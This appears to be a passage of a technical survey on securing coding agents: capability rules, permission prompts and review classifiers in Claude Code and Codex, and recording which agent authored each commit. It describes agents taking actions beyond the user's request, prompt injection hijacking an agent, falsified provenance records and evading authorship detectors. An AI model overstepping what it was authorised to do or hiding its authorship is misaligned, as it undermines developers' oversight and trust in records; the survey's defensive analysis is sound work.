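Hardy's remedy for the compiler required the user to hand over a right along with the name of the output file. A developer who tells an agent to "fix the timeout and push it" hands over no right, so the agent must work out from the sentence which of its existing rights to use. If it holds one capability for a working branch and another for the main branch, both are genuine, and the instruction does not make clear which one the developer meant.

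Rajani and colleagues' proof that capabilities can't stop every confused deputy depends on this difference. Capabilities prevent attacks by *explicit designation*, in which the requester supplies the reference that the deputy uses, but not attacks by *implicit designation*, in which the deputy already holds the reference and the other party only influences what the deputy does with it. Most instructions to a coding agent are implicit. An ambient change is too, because it alters what the agent publishes without giving it a new reference.

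A programmer can write fixed rules for which capability a compiler uses, then check the code. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's choice of capability depends on its prompt and is probabilistic. A developer therefore can't establish that the agent will always use each capability for its intended purpose.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, agrees that capabilities address the original problem, in which a program receives one request and acts on it. In a longer chain of actions, however, one program may hold rights from several unrelated sources. Gallo proposes that the system should also consider which request led to the current action. Let *C*₀ be the set of privileges that belong to the original request, and *Cᵢ* the set that step *i* may use. Each later step may keep or reduce this set but never add to it:

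*Cᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Cᵢ*

If *C*₀ doesn't include pushing to the main branch, no later step in that chain may push there, even if the agent has a valid key. The agent could use the same key in another task whose original request included the push. This ties the push command to the request it is supposed to serve, a link it currently lacks.

The rule works only if the system can tell which request caused each action and can intercept every action. It also doesn't specify how to derive *C*₀ from a sentence. A person can write out the privileges, as in PORTICO's contract. This restores much of what Hardy's user supplied but takes work for every kind of task. If a model writes them instead, it may misread the request. A person could check the privileges before the agent starts, which would probably be easier than checking each action later.

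### Narrow rights as a limit on wrong choices

The designers of these systems argue that narrow, short-lived rights limit the harm when an agent chooses badly, but they do not claim that it will always choose correctly. In the timeout example, an agent that goes wrong after its extra access has ended can still damage the API file, but not the serialization file. Commey goes further and assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, so ZTAC's protection never depends on the model's judgment.

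Other recent systems apply the same idea. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues the agent a signed token for each approved tool call. In its sample policy for a bank, the right to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), an agent that passes work to another agent can hand over only rights it has itself, and canceling its rights also cancels any it passed on.

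This reply is convincing when the danger is that an agent will act outside its task, but much weaker when the action is permitted and its content is wrong. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that narrow tokens are not enough if an attacker can change the values in a legitimate call. AGENTCAP therefore also records where sensitive values came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in text that the policy treats as untrusted, AGENTCAP blocks the payment.

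With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against AGENTCAP in two standard sets of tests. Across the models that Suresh and Gao tested, AGENTCAP changed the share of tasks completed under attack by at most 4.18 percentage points. These results depend on a policy that correctly identifies trusted sources, just as PORTICO's results depend on its contract.

The method suits payments better than code. A payment has one recipient, which the user has often named. A commit may contain hundreds of lines that the model wrote after reading the user's request, the existing program, its documentation and perhaps a stranger's bug report. Refusing every line influenced by an untrusted source would block much of the agent's legitimate work.

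Tran-Truong and colleagues prove more generally that a system that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The public comment in GitLost was such a destination. In one test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced the share of runs with a leak from 84% to 20% while the agents still completed every task. Preventing the remaining leaks would require some control over content.

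Similarly, a capability for one branch, like the proxy in Claude Code on the web, controls where the agent pushes but not whose edits it pushes. ZTAC's approvals do more only because they also cover the content of the index.

It is hard to tell how well either system would work in everyday development. Both are research prototypes, and their authors designed and ran the tests. For most of PORTICO's results, the same contract both controlled the agent and determined whether it had broken the rules. Commey tested ZTAC with scripted requests on one small Python project, without connecting it to an existing coding agent, and kept finding new gaps while extending the tests. Santos-Grueiro has released a version of PORTICO that existing agents can use through MCP, so other teams can try it on their own projects.

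## Permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex: what asking the user costs

ZTAC's approvals protect a commit only if the reviewer reads the request. Claude Code and Codex make such requests through permission prompts, which show the user the proposed action and pause the agent until the user answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer a second model that can answer most of these requests for the user.

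### When each product asks

Claude Code has several *permission modes*, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Manual mode allows only reads without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Another mode also allows file edits, and a third, meant for isolated machines, skips nearly every prompt. In auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan.

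Users can add their own rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode. Without such rules, auto mode lets the agent edit most project files freely and sends most shell commands to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex relies more on a sandbox. By default, it can edit files and run commands inside the project directory, and it asks before using the network or changing anything outside that directory. According to OpenAI, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional setting that sends these requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. Codex once had a stricter policy, under which it asked before running any command outside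 a trusted set, but OpenAI removed that policy in version 0.149.0, according to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026).

| Mode, with no added rules | Edit a project file | Commit | Push to the project's own repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, auto | Runs | The classifier decides | The classifier decides, and normally allows it |
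| Codex, user as reviewer | Runs | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Codex, automatic review | Runs | The reviewer agent decides | The reviewer agent decides |

Codex asks for approval to commit because Git has to write to the `.git` directory, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says is read-only in Codex's sandbox. It also asks for approval to push because pushing needs network access.

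### How people answer

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to usage data in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission requests are harmless and a careful reader would accept them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which isn't subject to fatigue, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

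Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

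Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition makes people less attentive, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved them more quickly from the start. Developers might be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But dangerous commands are much rarer in real work than one per session, which probably makes them harder to notice.

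Many users turn off some or nearly all prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it's working. They seem to watch the agent's overall progress instead of checking each step. This can work when an agent is visibly doing the wrong thing, but users may not notice anything unusual when an agent commits a colleague's edit along with its own.

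### Asking less: sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. Other teams may see a different drop, depending on how often their work needs the network or files outside the project.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. More generally, OpenAI found that automatic review stopped for a person about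 200 times less often than manual approval.

Both companies have measured how often their automatic reviewers make mistakes. The Claude Code figures come from the August announcement and from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Reviewer | Mistake | Rate | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions |
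| Claude Code's classifier | Allowed an action that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 52 real cases that employees had refused or that Anthropic flagged later |
| Claude Code's classifier | Allowed an attempt to send data out | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Claude Code's classifier | Allowed a clearly dangerous command | 11% | The 1,053 commands in the tester study |
| Claude Code's classifier | Allowed an attack | 7%, down from 12% after changes | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company |
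| Codex's reviewer agent | Refused a request that a user had approved | 0.9% | Real requests from OpenAI sessions |
| Codex's reviewer agent | Allowed an overeager action | 9.7% | Synthetic cases |
| Codex's reviewer agent | Allowed an action caused by prompt injection | 0.7% | Synthetic cases of running outside code or leaking data |

The companies used different test cases, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. Some of the rates depend heavily on what the company counted. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering among the prompt injections, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They say the reviewer agent mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse.

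The 17% miss rate matters most here because it comes from real cases in which the agent was trying to help. It is also the least certain figure because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning to authorize a force push. The classifier has to infer from a sentence which rights the user meant the agent to use, and the same problem limits capabilities for coding agents.

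Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. A model also graded the harm.

### What a prompt leaves out at a commit or push

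In the tester study, the danger was visible in the command, but an ambient change usually isn't. In the `orders.py` example, agent A's request to commit its new timeout shows A's commit message but not the lines that Git will record, so it looks the same whether or not agent B has staged its error message. A request to run `git push` shows at most the name of a server and a branch.

If the agent stages and commits in a single command, the user can't check the index to see what the commit will include, because the command doesn't stage anything until the user approves it.

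A careful user can open the changes in another window before answering, but would see both the timeout and the error message without any sign that they came from different sessions. The user would have to remember what each agent was doing, and could easily mistake a reworded error message for part of A's task.

Claude Code's classifier has a similar gap. The requests that Claude Code itself sends for review include the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic removes the results because they could contain text meant to mislead the classifier. The requests may therefore show which edits A made with its editing tool without showing what else is in the index.

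The default rules in Anthropic's documentation take ownership into account when work might be lost. The classifier blocks an agent from amending a commit that its session did not create, and from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Claude Code runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and shows the classifier whether there is any. The documentation lists no similar check for an ordinary commit that includes another session's edit. Codex's written instructions have the same imbalance.

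For pushes, the classifier checks where the content is going and whether it includes secrets or other sensitive material. This could stop private code from reaching a public repository, but B's error message is neither secret nor headed for the wrong place.

Anthropic has also relaxed its rule on where an agent can push. When it introduced auto mode, it listed direct pushes to the main branch among the actions to block. Now an agent may push to any branch in its working repository, including main, unless another rule applies. The classifier judges pushes to other branches separately if their names suggest deployment, such as `production`. The server's branch protection still applies in every mode.

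This change weakens one of the original reasons for letting the agent edit project files without review, which was that people could check the edits later through version control. If the main branch is unprotected, the edits may already be public or deployed by the time anyone checks them.

Codex's reviewer agent gets more context, including the results of earlier commands, and can run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could in principle inspect the index before approving a commit. But it is meant to stop leaks, credential theft, weakened security and destructive actions, and an unfinished edit from another session doesn't fall into any of these categories.

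### Files that remain after the sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent can do while it runs, but the files the agent leaves behind can take effect later with someone else's rights. By default, an agent in a Docker sandbox can change anything in the project directory, and its changes appear on the user's computer immediately. Docker's *Workspace trust* tells users to review those files before trusting them, as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

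Some of the files can run code during ordinary work. A build file runs when the developer builds the project, a workflow file may run after a push, and an editor's settings can start a task when the developer opens the directory. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at points such as before a commit. Hooks need a separate check because they are in the `.git` directory and don't appear in `git diff`.

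A sandboxed agent may have no network access or credentials. If the developer's tools later run its files with both, those tools become confused deputies, as the agent did when it pushed the sandboxed test tool's settings file.

Codex and Claude Code reduce this risk by giving certain files extra protection. Codex's default sandbox blocks changes to `.git`, including the hooks, and Claude Code applies stricter rules to `.git` and editor settings. Build files are harder to protect because agents often have to change them.

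Docker's advice replaces many small decisions with one larger review at the end of a session. The developer no longer has to judge each command but may have to read several hundred changed lines, and can still skim them. Docker also offers an option to put the agent's work on a separate branch, but warns that this is a convenience, not a security boundary.

The review treats every change as untrusted, which is sensible for security but doesn't separate one session's edits from another's. OpenAI's *Codex* recommends starting from a directory with no uncommitted changes, so the agent's work is easier to isolate. That works as long as nobody else edits the same directory during the session.

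### Many prompts or a few

The argument against frequent prompts is that they teach people to accept without reading. Anthropic's experiment supports this fairly well, along with the case for letting a classifier handle routine commands. Manual review caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did and took up developers' time. Among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although more productive developers may be more likely to choose it.

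Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. The experiment suggests that few people review this carefully for long.

The opposing argument is for a few prompts at the point of publication. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a day but push only a few times, so prompting before each push takes much less of the user's attention than prompting before each command. ZTAC, by comparison, prompted about once every six operations. The user also has information that the classifier lacks, such as whether a colleague's half-finished edit is ready to publish.

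In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, compared with about 3% of individual permission prompts. Users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would catch a harmful or misplaced edit.

Under Anthropic's defaults, the classifier normally blocks production deployments and merges of pull requests that no person has approved. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. A team that also wants a prompt before every push can add an ask rule for `git push`. Telling Claude "don't push" works too, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

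None of these figures measure how well people review a commit or push. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so making prompts rarer is probably not enough. A prompt to approve publishing changes would have to show those changes and preferably point out files that the session never edited. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with another session's edit hidden in a commit. Some testers would see only the command, and others would see the changed lines.

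How much a publication prompt delays work also depends on where a team puts it. A prompt before every push can hold up overnight work and its tests, much like the approval rule for Copilot's workflows. If the main branch requires a person's approval, the agent can push to a working branch overnight and a person can review the changes before the merge, provided that no workflow deploys that branch or gives it access to sensitive credentials. The delay is easier to justify when a push goes straight to customers, because there is no later review before release.

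## Recording who wrote each change

A prompt before a push would be more useful if it showed which edits came from another session. A tool can do that only if something has recorded where each edit came from, and Git itself records this only coarsely.

### What a commit can establish

Git calculates a commit's identifier from its files, message, author and committer names, and the commit before it, so nobody can alter a commit without changing its identifier. A commit is therefore good evidence of what the files contained and which version they followed. The names are much weaker evidence of who wrote the change, because whatever process makes the commit can set them.

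Poehnelt's *Agent Identity for Git Commits* suggests distinguishing agents' commits from the developer's by giving each agent a bot's name through environment variables that apply to one command at a time. This works if somebody sets it up for every agent, but any other program can use the same name.

A trailer is just as easy to write. According to GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors*, anyone can credit a co-author by adding a line of text to the end of the commit message. The co-author doesn't have to confirm it.

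A signature is harder to fake. The committer signs the commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this content. Hutchings, a product director at GitHub, describes signing as a way for a user or a bot to vouch for a commit's integrity. But the signature covers the whole commit, including any lines the signer has never seen. If agent A signs a commit that includes an error message agent B wrote in `orders.py`, the signature is valid and doesn't show that B was involved.

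If Git on a developer's laptop is set to sign commits automatically, an agent running there signs with the developer's key. GitHub can then show the commit as verified even if the developer has neither written nor read it.

### A repository written entirely by agents

Usually nobody can tell how often the names Git records are wrong, because the true authors are unknown. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. The team used coding agents to write a computer-checked proof of one of the main components of MIP* = RE, a landmark theorem in quantum complexity theory. People set the goals and audited the result, but language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits.

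| How Git recorded the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an agent's account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with a trailer naming an agent | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Only 788 commits (28.4%) had any agent marker. Anyone going by the author field alone would credit people with 2,314 commits (83.3%), although people wrote none of the commits.

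The agents' names were missing because, early in the project, sessions in the developers' terminals used whatever Git credentials they found on the machine, not because anyone was trying to hide the agents. The team set up bot accounts and trailers only later. The missing names did little harm to the proof, because the proof checker Lean verifies each step no matter who wrote it. Most software has no such checker, so reviewers rely more on knowing where a change came from.

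This is only one project, and an unusual one. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) looked for the same problem in AIDev, a large dataset of GitHub pull requests. Of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit signs of an agent, such as a trailer naming one or a link to its session. The true share is probably higher, since this method can't find an agent that left no sign. A classifier that judged only style and structure rated 693 (10.5%) as more likely to be an agent's work. Ghaleb treats that as an upper bound, but the classifier was trained on the same doubtful labels and could miss an agent that writes like a person.

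A marker's presence is more informative than its absence, since people have little reason to credit an agent that took no part. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) identified 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories by searching author names and co-author trailers for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot". A search like this could mistake a person named Claude for the agent, but the bigger problem is that it misses agent commits that have no marker.

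An author's name can be right for a change as a whole but wrong for some of its lines. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code added to 215 repositories by merged pull requests from agents and people. If the AIDev dataset attributed a pull request to an agent, they counted all the code it added as the agent's. They call this code "agent-attributed" because the label comes from information about the pull request and doesn't establish who wrote the code. If a developer had rewritten one function before the merge, those lines would still count as the agent's. A commit that names one author has the same problem when one agent commits another's edits in a shared checkout.

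### How each product marks its commits

Vendors differ on who counts as the author, what marker to add and whether the user can remove it. The table compares three agents from the earlier cases with Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition.

| Product | Author of the commit | Other marks | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | The requester as co-author, a signature and a link to the session log | GitHub describes no setting to change this |
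| Devin | Devin, the user or both, depending on a setting | A signature, if the customer sets one up | Who appears as author and committer |
| Claude Code | The developer | A trailer naming Claude as co-author | The trailer's wording, or whether it appears |
| Codex | The developer | Usually none on the commit | Little to change |

Copilot's record is the most informative of the four. GitHub announced in March 2026 that each commit message would include a permanent link to the session's log (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, so a reviewer can look up why it made a change.

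The signatures followed in April. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says the signatures give users confidence that a commit "was genuinely made by the agent". A signature does show that Copilot made the commit, but not that it wrote every change in it. Copilot works in its own temporary environment, where another session's edits are unlikely to turn up, but a build tool could still leave a stray change there for Copilot to sign.

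Devin used to be easy to recognize by its bot account, but its documentation now lists attribution modes ranging from "Devin only" to "You only". Outside enterprise accounts, each user chooses a mode, so two colleagues may leave different records of the same kind of work.

Signing makes the choice more confusing. GitHub checks a signature against the committer's email address, so a shared Devin key produces verified commits only when Devin is the committer. One mode that meets this condition is "You as author, Devin as committer", which gives the commit a verified badge and a human author even if Devin wrote all of it.

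Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding tools and found that vendors credit agents in opposite ways. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person as co-author, while Claude Code puts the agent in the co-author trailer. A search for agents in the author field would therefore find Copilot's commits but miss Claude Code's.

The markers also change over time. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note that Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A drop in marked commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than less use of agents.

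*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carried any marker, because Codex marks the pull request instead. In October 2025, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found about 2.1 million GitHub matches for Codex's usual branch names, but only 305 for its email address in commits (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026).

Pull requests can fill some of these gaps. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) used traces in pull requests to identify 331 agent commits that messages and accounts did not reveal, an increase of 24%. But a pull request is stored on GitHub, so someone who has only a copy of the repository can't use it.

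### Detecting agents without markers

If an agent leaves no marker, it might still be recognizable from its writing. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed all explicit signs of an agent and trained several programs to recognize commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules.

Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detectors would rate the agent's as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a modest error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. In a project with 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the most precise detector would flag about 88 commits, around 29 by agents and 59 by people. It would miss the other 30 agent commits.

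The real performance may be somewhat better. The researchers counted any commit without a recognized marker as human, so some of the apparent false alarms could be agents' work. Such labels can be very inaccurate, as they are in the MIP* = RE repository.

Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and people's had 10. When the researchers compared commits similar in size and message length, one detector's success at ranking Claude Code's commits fell from 79% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An agent could probably avoid detection if its user told it to write short messages.

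Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar agents and when an agent's commits change over time. The program that did best on familiar agents ranked Claude Code's commits correctly only 52% of the time when its training data included none of them. For Copilot, the success rate fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, as fewer of its commits used a standard template.

Ghaleb got stronger results for whole pull requests, which contain more text, but tested on equal numbers from agents and people. The pull requests a maintainer receives are usually far less evenly split.

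Detection works especially poorly on laundered changes. When agent A commits agent B's edit, the commit carries A's message and none from B. A detector could correctly conclude that an agent made the commit without showing that two sessions contributed to it.

A mistaken accusation can also do harm. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no marker of AI use, and nothing in them could settle the dispute. The researchers conclude that AI detection can help decide which commits to review first, but that tools should record authorship when they make the commit.

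### Records for each line

`git blame` traces each line to a commit and shows the author named there, so its output is wrong if that name is wrong. A later change to a line's spacing can also make it show whoever changed the spacing instead of the original author.

Two newer projects record the origin of lines directly. Agent Trace is an open format published by the makers of Cursor. For each file, a coding tool lists ranges of lines and labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The tool can also add the model's name and a link to the conversation. Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that collects similar information from coding agents as they edit. When somebody commits, Git AI saves this information in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit.

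Either could repair the `orders.py` history. A's tool would report line 10 and B's would report line 80. If A then committed both changes, the record could still link the error message to B's session, and a reviewer could ask B's user whether that change was ready.

A record of who wrote each change is weakest for edits that no tool reports. An agent may change a file through a shell command, and a build tool or formatter may rewrite it without any agent's involvement. If the record treats every unreported line as human, a stray change from a build tool will appear to be the developer's work. It is much safer, though less tidy, to label such lines "unknown".

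The software that writes these records can also falsify them. An agent with the developer's login can usually change Git notes or trace files, because they are on the same machine and have no special protection. This matters little when two agents working as intended have mixed up their work, but a lot if an attacker has used prompt injection to take control of one of them.

### Records for each step

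Other systems record who carried out each step between an edit and a release. They use signatures to make the record hard to forge, but they don't track individual lines.

With in-toto, a project signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a list of its input and output files, with their digests. If a file changes between two steps, the digests no longer match and a checker can reject the release. This could catch an ambient change that arrives after the commit and before the build. A change that was already in the working tree when the first recorded step began would pass, because it is part of that step's input.

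SLSA is a set of security levels for producing software, and its source track covers the repository. At the higher levels, the hosting service records how each version of a protected branch came about and enforces the branch's rules without gaps. The top level also requires two people to agree to each change. If an agent approves a change through a person's account, as at Bashi, the approval would still count as that person's.

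A third system, gittuf, stores its rules and a signed log of branch updates in the repository. Anyone with a copy can check whether each update was signed with an authorized key, without trusting GitHub. The rules can also limit which keys may be used to authorize changes to particular files. This would help separate agents from people only if the agents had their own keys.

The records differ in how they handle two common operations that replace commits. A rebase copies commits onto a different starting point, and a squash merge combines several commits into one.

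| Record | Who writes it | Could an agent alter it? | After a rebase or squash merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and trailers | The process that commits | Yes, when it makes the commit | A rebase normally keeps them. A squash leaves one author, with the others in trailers at best |
| Commit signature | The holder of the key | Only with access to the key, which it may have on a laptop | The new commit needs a new signature |
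| Copilot's session log | GitHub's service | It has no documented way to do so | The log remains, but the link is lost if the new message omits it |
| Agent Trace | The coding tool | Yes, if it can write to the place where the tool keeps the trace | Depends on the tool, because the format doesn't settle it |
| Git AI | The extension, from the agents' reports | Yes, on a shared login | The extension carries the record over locally. A merge on the server needs its own job |
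| in-toto | Whoever performs the step | Only with that step's key | The new commit has a new digest and needs a new statement |
| SLSA source track | The hosting service | Not without control of the service | The service records the new version but not who wrote each line |
| gittuf | Whoever updates the branch | It can add entries with a key it holds, but can't secretly rewrite old ones | The log shows that the branch moved, but not who wrote each line |

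No record in the table both identifies the author of each line and stays out of an agent's reach. Farrag and Saber point out another gap in the signed systems in-toto and SLSA, which can establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

### What the records cost

Transcripts can take up far more space than names and line numbers. Lu and colleagues counted 30.1 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in their project's usage records, or about 238,000 for each line of the finished proof. Most of this was the same material sent to the models repeatedly, so an archive without the repeats would be far smaller. The models' output came to 85.7 million tokens, or roughly 680 per line.

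Even this well-documented project had gaps in its records. Entries covering 6.49 billion tokens had lost their dates, and some automated workflows had kept no token counts. A team that wants complete records has to plan for them before the work starts.

Transcripts also raise privacy problems, because people paste error logs, customer details and sometimes passwords into them. According to GitHub, anyone with access to a repository can see its Copilot cloud sessions, and users can archive those sessions but can't delete them. This keeps the sessions available for audits, but a developer who pastes in something sensitive can't delete the session to remove it.

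Records of local sessions, by contrast, may not last long enough. Anthropic says that Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, and users can stop it from saving transcripts altogether. This protects the user, but 30 days is too short for an investigation like Manji's, which relied on saved transcripts from a twelve-week period. A reasonable compromise is to keep the session identifier, user, model and list of edited lines for a long time, and the full conversation for a few months with restricted access.

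Somebody also has to maintain the setup. To get verified commits from Devin, a customer needs a dedicated GitHub account, a key stored in Devin's settings and the right authorship mode. A key created during a session disappears when the session ends. If the email addresses on the key, the commit and the GitHub account don't match, GitHub shows a valid signature as unverified.

The least visible drawback of marking commits is false confidence among reviewers. A reviewer may read a verified badge as proof that the named author wrote the code, or take a missing agent marker to mean that a person did. Both mistakes become more likely as marking improves, because people get used to relying on it. If 95% of agents' commits were marked, the other 5% could look more trustworthy than they do today.

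### Using a record to stop a change

An authorship record helps people trace a laundered change after someone notices it. With line-level records, the developer in the `orders.py` example could undo A's timeout without removing B's message. To keep B's message out of the commit, a program has to check the record and refuse to commit that change.

Existing checks are narrower than a record of who wrote each change. GitHub lets a project require signed commits, and this rule kept Copilot's cloud agent out of such projects until the agent began signing its commits. But a signed commit containing another session's edit would still pass. npm also accepted version 2.3.0 of Cline without the signed provenance that earlier releases had.

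A check is also only as reliable as the record it uses. In Lu and colleagues' project, an automatic repair workflow halted after five consecutive commits whose subject lines marked them as automated repairs. Any commit without the marker reset the count, so an agent that omitted it by mistake could have kept the repairs going past the limit.

For ambient changes, a useful check would compare the session that wrote each line in a commit with the session trying to publish it. It would hold A's commit because line 80 came from B, and ask a person whether to include that line. The record of who wrote each line would have to come from a program outside the agents' control. ZTAC's broker could plausibly keep this record, since an agent's file edits already go through it.

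It is hard to decide whether the check should accept lines of unknown origin. Refusing them would keep the sandboxed test tool's altered settings file out of the main branch, but it would also block formatted code, updated dependency lists and everything the developer typed in an editor that doesn't report its edits. People would soon want a way to bypass the check for these changes. If the check accepted lines of unknown origin, it would catch mix-ups between agents that report their edits but miss most other ambient changes.

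Most teams can get much of the benefit of a line-level record with less work by giving each session its own worktree and its own name in Git. Nearly every change in the worktree then comes from that session or the tools it runs, so one name per commit is roughly right. A line-level record is worth the extra work mainly where agents have to share a directory, or where the merged code is sensitive enough that someone will later need to know exactly who wrote it.
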